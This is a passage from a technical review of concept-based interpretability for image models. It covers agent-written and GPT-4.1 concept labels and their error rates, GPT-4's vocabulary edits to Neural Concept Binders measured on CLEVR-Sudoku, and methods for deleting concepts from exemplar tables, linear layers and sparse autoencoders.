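| 50 | Sparse regression on biased pictures | 0.779 |
| 22 | At random | 0.705 |
| 22 | Sparse regression on biased pictures | 0.757 |
| 22 | MAIA's verdicts | 0.837 |
| 147 | Sparse regression tuned on balanced pictures | 0.830 |
| 22 | Sparse regression on balanced pictures | 0.865 |

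Using fewer units did not help by itself, since both other ways of choosing 22 units from biased data did worse than keeping all 50. The gain from 0.779 to 0.837 therefore came from which units MAIA chose. A team with balanced pictures could do slightly better without an agent, so the method is most useful when such pictures are unavailable. The test was also easy in some respects, because the backgrounds were the only planted fault and are simple to recognise and generate.

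MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or looked for evidence that confirmed its first hypothesis. The image tools also sometimes failed, particularly when asked to remove something, so the developers prompted MAIA to request replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. Descriptions improved with a better image generator. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced an agent that proposes and tests hypotheses about which visual attributes a whole model relies on.

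Giving an agent more tools and more rounds of testing makes the names it produces more reliable but more expensive. Stammer and colleagues consider the cost too high for thousands of features but acceptable for the few dozen that AnyBottle selects. The agent can still be wrong. For example, MAIA gave the name "fuel nozzle" to what was probably a chainsaw handle.

### Why a name is only a hypothesis

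All these methods name a concept from a small sample of pictures, so their names can be as inexact as the names people give. For example, removing a feature named "water" may also remove the model's response to wet roads. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore treat a name as a hypothesis that is often difficult to confirm. They train a new concept layer to fit the name instead of trying to prove that the name fits the original feature.

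The procedure begins with the features of a sparse autoencoder and drops those that are almost never active. It then has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 sees ten pictures that activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the inactive pictures are random and half closely resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 writes a name, which must not be the name of a class.
2. The procedure merges concepts whose names are nearly identical in meaning.
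3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 pictures per concept as containing it or not. It receives them in grids of 25, together with a reference grid of the 25 pictures that activate the feature most.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the encodings, while the encoder's weights stay frozen. A sparse linear prediction layer then learns to predict the class from the new concept values.

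No picture needs a label for every concept. The training loss counts only the set $\Omega$ of picture–concept pairs that GPT-4.1 labelled:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega} \mathrm{BCE}(\hat z_{ik}, z_{ik})$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is 1 if GPT-4.1 marked concept $k$ as present in picture $i$ and 0 if not, and $\hat z_{ik}$ is the layer's prediction. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label.

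Naming a concept costs about $0.02 and labelling it about $0.14. Naming and labelling 278 bird concepts therefore costs about $44, and labelling alone costs about $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. De Santis and colleagues compared models whose decisions depended mostly on about five concepts. Their bird classifier reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the unrestricted network, and their ImageNet classifier reached 72.2%, compared with 76.2%.

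This helps reviewers because a verdict on "water" now applies to a value that the layer learned from pictures labelled for water. But if nearly all the pictures labelled "water" also show sky, the layer can still learn to use the sky instead, and De Santis and colleagues know of no systematic way to rule this out. Leakage also remains. When the bird classifier could use ten or more concepts per decision, it did about as well with random words in place of the concept names.

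The labels contain many errors. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human ones for 293 bird attributes, using 25 pictures for each. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label 65.9% of the time when given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when also given reference pictures. Showing it one picture at a time instead of a grid raised agreement to 74.0%, but would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, each of which came from a single non-expert worker.

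They also checked whether bad reference pictures mislead the model. For each attribute, they replaced five of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of some other attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked as positive 23.2% of new pictures with that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The difference could be chance, but with only one such picture per grid, the test could easily have missed a small effect. The 19.8% is a larger problem, because GPT-4.1 gave a positive label to about one in five pictures that lacked the attribute according to the human labels.

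### Repairing the labels with a few hundred human annotations

People don't have to relabel everything to correct such errors. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a small set of human annotations with the encodings of a pretrained model. Their idea is that the model's answers about single pictures may be poor even when its encodings place similar pictures close together. For each concept they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value for a new picture from annotated pictures with similar encodings. The similarity between two encodings is

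$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a - z_b\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where the data determine $\alpha$ and $\rho$. An annotated picture at distance $\rho$ counts for 61% of the maximum similarity, and one at distance $3\rho$ for about 1%. The process is less certain where few annotated pictures are nearby. Debole and colleagues used this uncertainty to decide which concepts people should annotate next. They began with 40 pictures and added 60 at a time until they had 340.

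The table compares the resulting concept values with human labels, using F1 scores averaged over concepts. The model-labelled column shows the best of three existing methods that get their labels from vision-language models. The Gaussian process here uses CLIP's encodings.

| Pictures | Share annotated | Model-labelled | New network, same number of pictures | Gaussian process | New network, all pictures annotated |
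|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The Gaussian process beat the model-made labels on all four sets, though only slightly for birds. With encodings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the score for birds rose to 0.89. For faces and skin lesions, a plain linear model on DINOv3's encodings did at least as well as the Gaussian process, so the human annotations mattered more there than the choice of method. The Gaussian process was also much better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the concepts were present. This helps a reviewer see which concept values to doubt.

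Task accuracy would not have revealed the poor labels. On the computer-generated shapes, one classifier trained on a model's labels scored 0.96 on its task but only 0.57 on its concepts. Anyone who buys or builds such a classifier should check its concepts separately, against at least some human labels.

The repair can take a lot of labelling even when the percentages are small. Fully annotating 340 bird pictures for 112 concepts requires 38,080 yes-or-no labels, although labelling only the uncertain concepts can reduce this. Debole and colleagues also worked with concepts that already had agreed meanings. They left out methods that discover their own concepts because there are no correct labels to compare them with. People would first have to agree on what each discovered concept means.

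### How reliable and repeatable the descriptions are

Early tests measured how closely machine descriptions resembled human ones. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues applied MILAN to networks it had not seen in training and used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare its descriptions with human ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for an older method that assigns one word from a fixed list. Its mistakes included "noodle dishes" for a unit that responded to brass instruments and other things, and "athletes" for one that a person had described as "the crowd".

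To test descriptions against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used an object detector to build 85 artificial units, each responding to a concept they had chosen. Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to a human expert's 53% of the time, which puts MAIA about level with experts on simple concepts. These figures don't show how often the descriptions were right, because the judges had to pick one even when both were poor.

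The best recent figures are for GPT-4.1's labels, which showed 66% to 74% agreement, depending on how the pictures were presented. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and De Santis and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. A team planning to use a newer model can repeat the test on a few hundred pictures with trusted labels.

There is much less evidence on whether a second review would give the same result. The closest evidence comes from De Santis and colleagues, who replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 and also used an open model to compare the names. The bird vocabulary shrank from 278 concepts to 195, the skin-lesion vocabulary from 73 to 38 and the ImageNet vocabulary from 2,648 to 1,768. InternVL3.5 wrote more generic names, so the procedure merged more of them as duplicates. With about five concepts per decision, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for birds and 15.4 points on ImageNet.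 The underlying network's features had not changed, so the choice of reviewing model alone can determine whether a concept is kept.

Their main results vary by only 0.05 to 0.21 points between runs, but all the runs share one set of labels from GPT-4.1, so this spread doesn't include variation in GPT-4.1's answers. A team can measure that variation by having GPT-4.1 name a sample of concepts several times, changing the order or choice of example pictures, and counting how often the verdict changes. At $0.02 per name, naming 100 concepts five times costs about $10. The check matters most when a rule compares descriptions with each other, as in GPT-4's review of the Binder's clusters, because a change of wording can then look like a fault in the concept.

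## How inconsistent descriptions delete useful concepts

In 2024 Stammer, Wüst and colleagues let GPT-4 edit the vocabularies of several trained Neural Concept Binders. On CLEVR, the harder of their two sets of pictures, the edits helped a little when a later step had few examples to learn from, but did harm when it had more. They attributed the harm to inconsistent descriptions. The arithmetic of their deletion rule makes this plausible, but wrong merges could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

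### A Sudoku with objects in place of digits

*Neural Concept Binder* introduced a puzzle called CLEVR-Sudoku to test whether the Binder's concepts are good enough for a task where small mistakes can cause failure. In an ordinary Sudoku, each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and three-by-three box of an 81-cell grid. In CLEVR-Sudoku, the filled cells show objects instead of digits. All objects that stand for the same digit share a combination of properties, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. Each puzzle has its own combinations and comes with up to ten example pictures per digit. Only shape and colour determine the digit in the CLEVR-Easy version, while size and material also matter in the CLEVR version.

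The solver works in four steps:

1. The Binder turns each example picture into a list of symbols.
2. A decision tree, which classifies by asking a series of questions about the symbols, learns from the examples which symbols go with which digit.
3. The tree assigns a digit to every picture in the grid.
4. An ordinary Sudoku program fills the empty cells by ruling out digits that break the rules, trying the remaining ones and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction.

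When the solver received the objects' true properties instead of the Binder's symbols, it completed every puzzle, even with one example per digit. Its failures therefore come from the descriptions. The main tests left 30 cells empty, so the tree had to classify 51 pictures, all of them correctly, for the solver to succeed. If a tree were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would classify all 51 correctly in only about 60% of puzzles (0.99^51).

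### How the two reviewers reached their verdicts

GPT-4 did not decide directly which concepts to keep. It wrote descriptions, and a fixed rule turned them into edits:

1. GPT-4 looked at six images, each made up of many small pictures of objects. It listed the properties it saw and their possible values, such as "cube" and "cylinder" for shape. The prompt told it to ignore the background and the objects' brightness and reflectivity.
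2. It then received images with up to 25 exemplars each, one object per small picture, and listed the values for every object. It could use only words from its own list.
3. If no single word appeared in the descriptions of all of a concept's exemplars, the rule removed the concept.
4. If one word appeared in the descriptions of all the exemplars of two concepts in the same block, the rule merged them.

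The other reviewer was a simulated human. The developers trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true properties from the Binder's symbols, measured how important each concept was to the tree's predictions and deleted the unimportant ones. The simulation didn't include looking at pictures or proposing merges.

### Puzzles solved before and after the edits

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three Binders trained from different random starting points.

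| Pictures | Vocabulary | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Unedited | 6.13 | 47.30 | 54.95 | 63.21 |
| CLEVR-Easy | Edited by GPT-4 | 34.61 | 48.25 | 54.31 | 61.83 |
| CLEVR-Easy | Edited by simulated human | 54.41 | 64.00 | 67.07 | 70.10 |
| CLEVR | Unedited | 0.01 | 12.36 | 26.62 | 38.24 |
| CLEVR | Edited by GPT-4 | 1.11 | 16.18 | 21.76 | 27.75 |
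| CLEVR | Edited by simulated human | 3.23 | 36.19 | 44.80 | 48.97 |

On CLEVR-Easy, GPT-4's edits helped greatly with one example per digit and made little difference otherwise. On CLEVR, they raised the share of solved puzzles from 12.36% to 16.18% with three examples but lowered it from 38.24% to 27.75% with ten. The simulated human's edits helped in all eight settings. The three Binders differed so much that many of the gaps in the table are smaller than the spread between runs. A further set of results leaves out poorly trained encoders.

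With five examples, GPT-4's edits lowered the share solved on CLEVR by about 16% in relative terms, whether 10 or 50 cells were empty. The share fell from 21.18% to 17.76% with 10 empty cells, and from 34.79% to 29.12% with 50.

The tree's errors on single pictures show the same reversal. With ten examples on CLEVR, GPT-4's edits raised the error rate from 4.49% to 7.16%, or from 2.3 to 3.7 wrong pictures per puzzle. With one example, they lowered it from 48.54% to 34.10%, compared with 42.32% after the simulated human's edits. GPT-4 therefore did remove or merge some concepts that mislead a tree trained on few examples.

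Stammer, Wüst and colleagues charted the number of deletions but did not list exact counts. On CLEVR-Easy, GPT-4's descriptions led to a few deletions, fewer than the simulated human made. On CLEVR, the number of deletions from GPT-4's descriptions was much higher and varied more between the three Binders.

### Why a rule that requires full agreement is fragile

The developers did not report how often GPT-4's descriptions were right. A calculation that is not in their paper shows how accurate the descriptions would need to be. Suppose a concept is sound and all 25 of its exemplars are purple. Suppose also that each description has a probability of 0.95 of including the word "purple", and that errors are independent. The concept survives only if all 25 descriptions include the word, which has a probability of

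$$0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$$

The rule would delete almost three quarters of such concepts, although 95% of the descriptions are right. If the rule instead tolerated up to $t$ misses, the probability of survival would be

$$\sum_{m=0}^{t}\binom{25}{m}(1-p)^m\,p^{25-m}$$

where $p$ is the probability that one description is right. With $p = 0.95$ and $t = 5$, this is about 0.999.

| Accuracy of each description | No misses allowed | Two misses allowed | Five misses allowed |
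|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| 99% | 0.78 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Keeping 95% of sound concepts without allowing any misses would require descriptions that are 99.8% accurate. Showing GPT-4 more exemplars of a sound concept makes the concept more likely to be deleted. At 95% accuracy, a sound concept with five exemplars survives with a probability of 0.77.

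With few exemplars, a useless concept can also survive by chance, even if the descriptions are perfect. For example, a concept that captures only an object's position is useless for these puzzles. If it has five exemplars and their other properties vary at random, there is a 13% chance that all five share a size, material, shape or colour, in which case the concept is kept.

The rule can also delete a good concept even when GPT-4 makes no mistake. If 24 exemplars are purple and one is blue, no colour covers all 25. Deleting the blue exemplar would be better, and the Binder allows this, but under its protocol GPT-4 could only keep, merge or remove whole concepts.

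These survival figures change if errors come in groups. Suppose GPT-4 describes every exemplar correctly in 95% of images and gets every exemplar wrong in the other 5%. The average accuracy is still 95%, but 95% of sound concepts now survive whether the rule allows no misses or five, because tolerating misses helps only when the errors are scattered.

There is evidence that errors in crowded pictures depend on which objects appear together. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4V, to list the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes. The models made more errors when objects shared features in ways that made them easy to mix up. For example, a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X. In a separate counting task, accuracy was very high for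 up to five objects and dropped sharply with six or more.

An image of 25 small solids looks like a hard case by these standards, although each solid has its own small picture, which may reduce mix-ups. But if the objects are all exemplars of one valid colour concept, such as purple, mix-ups between them can't delete that concept, because swapping the colours of two purple objects does no harm. Inconsistent names are more likely to delete it, for instance if GPT-4's list contains both "purple" and "violet" and the exemplars are split between the two words.

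### How one common word could merge everything

The rule can also delete too little and merge too much. All objects in CLEVR-Easy are large and metallic, and the prompt for the property list mentions size and material as examples of properties. If GPT-4 had put "large" on its list and used it for every object, every concept's exemplars would share that word, so the rule would delete nothing, not even the cluster of mixed colours. Every pair of concepts would also share the word, so the rule would merge each block into one concept that carries no information.

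This is also a deduction from the rule, and the results show that it did not happen to a whole vocabulary. A tree with no information would be wrong about eight times in nine, so if this had happened to even one of the three Binders, the average error rate would have been at least 29%. With three examples on CLEVR-Easy, it was 3.21%. It may still have happened in single blocks, since other blocks can hold the same information. It could also have happened to some pairs of concepts, for instance if GPT-4 called nearby objects "large" and distant ones "medium".

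Inconsistent wording also makes merges less likely. To merge purple-1 and purple-2, which have 25 exemplars each, the rule requires the same word in all 50 descriptions. If the reviewer uses the right word 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.95^50, or about 0.08. A reviewer with inconsistent wording would therefore delete many good concepts and leave most true duplicates in place. Consistency isn't enough, however, because a reviewer that always uses a word that fits everything would delete too little and merge too much.

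### Whether the developers' explanation holds

Stammer, Wüst and colleagues argue that GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions caused it to remove or merge too much information. The calculation supports this for deletions. But it suggests that inconsistent descriptions would lead to fewer merges, so if wrong merges did damage, they probably had another cause, such as a word that was too general.

The developers always applied deletions and merges together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The scores on CLEVR-Easy suggest that merges mattered, because GPT-4's edits there raised the share of puzzles solved from one example by 28 points with only a few deletions. Those few may have been well chosen, but much of the gain likely came from merging duplicates. If so, bad merges could do real harm on the other set of pictures.

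The high number of deletions on CLEVR is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the Binder's concepts come from blocks for position or irrelevant content. Their exemplars usually share no word from a list of colours, shapes, sizes and materials, so a perfect reviewer following the same rule would delete most of them too. The totals don't show how many useful concepts GPT-4 deleted along with them.

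Three more tests would help settle the question: one with only GPT-4's deletions, one with only its merges, and one with the same number of deletions chosen at random. A team could also score the descriptions against the true properties of every object, which are known because a computer generated the pictures.

The simulated human's success is weak evidence of how well people would do. The paper's appendix shows that the simulated reviewer worked from true property labels, which a person looking at an unlabelled vocabulary wouldn't have, although the main text describes both reviewers as judging pictures of exemplars. The simulated reviewer was also the same kind of classifier as the one in the Sudoku solver, so it kept the concepts useful to such a classifier. Its results do show that good deletions can help a great deal, and that the vocabularies contained many concepts worth deleting.

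We also can't assume that people describe concepts better than models do. Chiaburu and colleagues gave their prediction task for "branches" and "water" to a pipeline built on Gemma, Google's open model, as well as to people. Gemma did better than the human participants on both features, even though it worked from captions instead of the pictures and had to predict activity on a finer scale. Two features are too few to rank people and models in general, but in the CBDebug study, a language model deleted more concepts than people did.

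### Why extra examples make a lost distinction costlier

GPT-4's edits did the most harm when the tree had the most training examples. This makes sense because an edit has two effects, and extra examples change the balance between them.

Removing irrelevant concepts helps a tree that has few examples. Suppose a block contains two concepts that have nothing to do with the digit and that each object falls into one of them at random. With $n$ examples per digit, the probability that these concepts perfectly separate two given digits by accident is

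$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2n} = 2^{1-2n}$$

This is 50% with one example, 3% with three and about one in 500,000 with ten. A tree with one example per digit can easily pick such a block and then fail on the grid. Ten examples are usually enough to rule out the useless block, so the tree improves little when a reviewer deletes it.

A lost distinction has the opposite pattern. If large and small objects receive the same symbols in every block, the tree cannot learn to tell them apart, however many examples it gets. CLEVR allows 96 combinations of shape, colour, size and material. If each puzzle uses nine of them at random, about 34% of puzzles contain two digits that differ only in size, and the solver will almost always fail on these. With ten examples, the solver would fail many puzzles that it could otherwise complete, but with one example the lost distinction makes almost no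 difference, because the solver completes only 0.01% of puzzles even with the unedited vocabulary.

Losing one colour distinction, such as that between red and purple, would affect only about 9% of puzzles. The model also loses a property only when it is deleted from every block that records it, so a single bad deletion might do no harm to a colour with duplicates in other blocks, such as grey. The risk grows with the number of deletions, because a reviewer who makes hundreds is more likely to remove every copy of something useful.

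A team that tests an edited vocabulary with only a few examples may therefore approve an edit that does harm later. It should also test with as many examples as the final system will have.

### Whether a newer model would do better

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The developers' code repository, ml-research's *NeuralConceptBinder*, contains the trained Binders, the puzzles and the notebooks for both reviewers, so a team could rerun the edits with a current model without training a new encoder.

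Newer models are better at understanding pictures. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the top score, 94.0%, on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, and its three runs ranged only from 93.4% to 94.7%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (2026) also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many image tasks consistently.

Even so, if descriptions were 94% accurate, only 21% of sound concepts would survive a rule that requires 25 out of 25. Naming the colour of a plain solid is probably easier than most benchmark questions, so a current model may well get closer to the 99.8% that the rule needs. The narrow range between runs doesn't settle this, because a model can get the same total twice while making different mistakes.

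Recent research still finds inconsistency. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that modern models are noticeably worse at matching features to objects when scenes are cluttered or objects share features. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) examines questions about a concept in general, such as what dogs are like. The answers shouldn't depend on the accompanying picture, but models named different attributes when a picture was added or when it framed its subject differently. When asked about an animal, they used more words for physical attributes if a picture was added. An exemplar's viewpoint or surroundings might similarly affect its description.

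The closest later method avoids the agreement rule. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) introduced ESCHER, in which a language model proposes concepts as text and a vision-language model critiques them. The language model revises the concepts over several rounds using this feedback, which includes a contrastive score. This ties each revision to how well the concepts help with recognition, so a change of wording matters less. However, ESCHER edits lists of words, so its results don't show how a newer model would review clusters of exemplars.

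### Making the verdicts less fragile

Several changes to the protocol should reduce these errors, though no published study has tested them on the Binder. The figures below are calculations that assume independent errors.

The easiest change is to use a better word list. GPT-4 was limited to a fixed list, but it had written the list itself. A team can write its own, with one word for each distinction that matters and no near-synonyms such as "purple" and "violet". The team should leave out any word that fits nearly every picture, which it can find by counting how often each word appears in the descriptions. It can also check which property each block records and compare only words for that property. Then the word "large" could not keep a mixed colour concept from being removed or cause red to be merged with purple.

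Merging concepts requires a stricter test than whether their descriptions share a word. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models justify their answers about pictures, includes a prompt for cleaning a list of visual concepts. Under its rule, the model should merge two concepts only if they would produce indistinguishable photographs in most contexts. This rule keeps both "road" and "street". Applied to the Binder, the rule would merge purple-1 with purple-2 but keep large red objects separate from large purple ones.

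Showing the model one exemplar at a time should prevent mix-ups between objects. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, searched for a target among other objects, its attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. Training models to give the coordinates of each object in turn eliminated the mix-ups. A team that can't retrain its reviewing model can separate the exemplars in a similar way by sending each in its own request. This takes 25 requests instead of one, and the gain may be modest, as it was for GPT-4.1's labels.

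Repeating each description also helps. If a single description is right 95% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 99.3% of the time, and the chance that a sound concept passes the 25-out-of-25 rule rises from 28% to 83%. With five descriptions per exemplar, it rises to 97%. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistake each time, for example because a shadow makes a purple cube look blue. Changing the crop, the order of the pictures or the wording of the prompt makes repeated mistakes less likely. Disagreement between the answers is also a warning sign. *PARC* (2025), a framework for testing how vision-language models respond to changes in prompts, found that models that were unreliable on a set of prompts also tended to be inconsistent on them.

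A vote threshold requires no extra resources. A rule that keeps any concept for which at least 20 of 25 descriptions share a word keeps 99.9% of sound concepts at 95% accuracy. With this many exemplars, few bad concepts pass by chance. If a concept has nothing to do with size, and half of all objects are large, the chance that 20 or more of its exemplars are the same size is only 0.4%. With five exemplars and a threshold of four, the chance is 37.5%, so concepts with few exemplars need more pictures before they can be judged. A threshold of 20 also keeps concepts with a few exemplars that really don't belong, which a reviewer can then delete individually.

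The reviewer also needs an "unsure" option. For example, the rule could keep a concept if 20 or more descriptions share a word, remove it if no word appears in more than 12, and send everything in between to a person. If the descriptions are only 80% accurate, the original rule would delete 99.6% of sound concepts, while the new one would delete fewer than one in a thousand and send about 38% to a person. Doubtful pairs should stay separate until someone has looked at them, because a prediction layer can learn from more examples that two symbols mean the same thing, but it can't recover a distinction that a merge has erased.

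## Removing a concept

Removing a concept from a table of exemplars means deleting entries. In a linear prediction layer, it means setting a weight to zero, and in a sparse autoencoder, it means deleting the weights that compute a feature. None of these operations changes the encoder, so the encodings still contain the information behind the concept, and that information may affect the answer in another way.

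### Deleting exemplars from a table

In *Neural Concept Binder*, when a person deletes a concept's exemplars from the table, the model gives each object that belonged to that concept the symbol of the nearest remaining exemplar.

Suppose a reviewer deletes purple-2 from the toy colour block. The nearest exemplar to the purple object at (0.8, 3.9) is then purple-1, at a distance of 0.81 instead of 0.22. The Binder still describes the object as purple, so the deletion is harmless and works much like a merge. If the reviewer deletes both purples, the nearest exemplar is grey, at a distance of 3.98. The Binder then describes the object as grey, without warning that the match is poor.

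Before deleting a concept, a team can create its own warning by computing how far each affected object would be from its new exemplar. In this block, grey and red are 4.0 apart, so a new distance of 0.81 is small, but 3.98 is about the distance between two different colours.

Deletion needs special handling when few concepts in a block would survive. The Binder's developers distinguished three cases:

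- **Two or more concepts survive.** The exemplars of the removed concepts disappear from the table, along with their symbols.
- **One concept survives.** The removed concepts keep their exemplars but now share a single symbol, which in effect means "other". If their exemplars disappeared, every object would receive the surviving symbol and the block would carry no information.
- **No concept survives.** All exemplars receive the same symbol. The block carries no information but stays in place, because later steps expect a fixed number of symbols per object.

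As a result, the same verdict can have different effects. Suppose a reviewer removes red and purple-2 from the toy block. Grey and purple-1 remain, so the object at (0.8, 3.9) becomes purple-1. If the reviewer also removes grey, only purple-1 remains. The exemplar of purple-2 then stays in the table as "other", so that object also becomes "other". Merging purple-2 into purple-1 before removing anything else would avoid this.

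### Setting a weight to zero

Setting a concept's weight to zero for one class leaves its weights for all other classes unchanged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried rescaling the class's remaining positive weights so that their sum stayed the same:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\text{sum of pruned weights}}{\text{sum of remaining weights}}\right)$$

For example, suppose every table in the training pictures appeared with a dog, so the class "table" has a weight of 3 for "dog", along with 2 for "wooden legs" and 1 for "flat top". Pruning "dog" leaves weights of 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the factor 1 + 3/3 = 2 gives 4 and 2, so the sum is still 6.

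Rescaling matters because pruning alone may not raise the correct class's score on pictures the model gets wrong. For example, a picture of a table without a dog, with concept values of 0, 1 and 1, scores 3 for "table" both before and after pruning. If another class scores 4, the model misclassifies the picture both times. With the rescaled weights, "table" scores 6 and the model classifies the picture correctly. In ten scenarios where Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew the spurious concept, pruning raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, and pruning with rescaling raised it by 9.3. The larger gain was less than half of what further training on pictures like the test ones achieved.

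### Deleting features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns an encoding $v$ into feature values $z$ and then rebuilds the encoding as $\hat v$:

$$z = \sigma(E(v - b)), \qquad \hat v = Dz + b$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a constant vector and $\sigma$ keeps only a few features active. Row $m$ of $E$ computes feature $m$, and column $m$ of $D$ holds what that feature adds to the rebuilt encoding. A person removes the feature by deleting that row and column. If $\sigma$ keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, deleting an active feature also lets the next strongest become active.

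The effect of removing a concept depends on what the next layer or model takes as input. A prediction layer that uses $z$ directly, as in AnyBottle, loses one input, while a model that uses the rebuilt encoding $\hat v$ loses everything the feature contributed to that encoding.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, studied removal on a large scale. Their method, CB-SAE, appeared in December 2025. They began with 65,536 features trained on a CLIP encoder and gave each feature two scores:

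- **Interpretability** measures how well a word fits the feature. An automatic tool compares the feature's activity across many pictures with CLIP's scores for each word on a list. The best match becomes the feature's name, and the strength of the match becomes its score.
- **Steerability** measures whether the feature can control another model's output. The test sets the feature to a high value while LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes a blank white picture in one word. The score is the similarity in meaning between this word and the feature's name.

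In a similar test, with all other features set to zero, activating a feature named "bathroom" produced the word "bathroom", while activating one named "race" produced "truth". Kulkarni and colleagues added the two scores, kept the 30,000 features with the highest totals and deleted the other 35,536.

They also measured what each feature contributed to reconstruction by setting the features to zero one at a time. In the table, "low" and "high" mean below and above the average score.

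| Interpretability | Steerability | Share of features | Average rise in reconstruction error (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 36% | 16 |
| Low | High | 25% | 11 |
| High | High | 19% | 3.9 |
| High | Low | 20% | 1.4 |

The features with low scores on both measures, which are the main targets for deletion, contributed the most. This measurement suggests that they carry a lot of information that nobody has managed to name, although the paper's main text calls them "largely inactive".

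To restore what the deletion removed, CB-SAE adds a small set of new features beside the surviving ones, whose weights stay frozen. Each new feature stands for a concept from the user's list that the surviving features lack. If $E'$ and $D'$ are the shortened matrices, the rebuilt encoding becomes

$$\hat v' = D'z' + b + D_{\text{cb}}\,\sigma_{\text{cb}}(c), \qquad c = E_{\text{cb}}(v - b)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{cb}}$ lets only the five strongest new concepts contribute. Training pursues three aims. The rebuilt encoding should match the original, each new feature should agree with CLIP's score for its concept, and the concept should still be detectable in the rebuilt encoding.

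After this repair, CLIP classified ImageNet pictures from the rebuilt encodings with 73.78% accuracy, compared with 74.07% for the original autoencoder. When Kulkarni and colleagues chose deletions by steerability alone, accuracy after the repair was 70.99%. Both deletion results were measured after the repair, so they don't show how much the deletion alone reduced accuracy.

CB-SAE aims to remove features that are hard to use, which may not be the spurious ones. For example, it keeps a feature named "lake" that reliably makes LLaVA answer "lake". This feature scores well on both measures, but it could be the one to remove from a seabird classifier. The repair could also undo such a removal. Training rewards the new features for rebuilding the original encoding, so they may learn to carry the deleted information under other names.

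The effect of a deletion also depends on how widely training has spread the information across features. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that zeroing the 50 most important features of a standard autoencoder lowered a classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. In an autoencoder trained to keep the same features active across consecutive frames, zeroing just ten lowered it from 20.2% to 10.9%. A small drop after removing features may therefore mean that other features carry the same information.

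### Estimating the result of retraining

The operations so far leave the other weights unchanged or only rescale them. Retraining the model without the concept would remove it more thoroughly, but can take hours. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to estimate the result of that retraining. These are a statistical tool for calculating how a model's weights would change if part of its training data changed.

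The calculation starts from the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and the loss $L_{\text{rest}}$, which counts only the concepts that remain. It takes one step towards the weights that would minimise this loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{rest}}(\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{rest}}$ gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly that slope changes. Suppose a model has a single weight, now 5, and the loss without the removed concept is $(\theta - 2)^2$. The slope at 5 is 6 and changes at a rate of 2, so the step is 6/2 = 3 and the new weight is 5 − 3 = 2, exactly at the minimum. A neural network's loss has a more complicated shape, so the step only approximates the minimum.

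For a concept bottleneck model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the removed concept's row of weights in place but require it to be zero, because the formula needs the old and new models to have the same number of weights.
2. Take one step to update the network that computes the concept values.
3. Recompute the concept values and take another step to update the prediction layer, whose inputs have changed.
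4. Delete the row of zeros and the matching weights in the prediction layer. If that layer is linear, this doesn't change any answer, because an input of zero adds nothing to a score.

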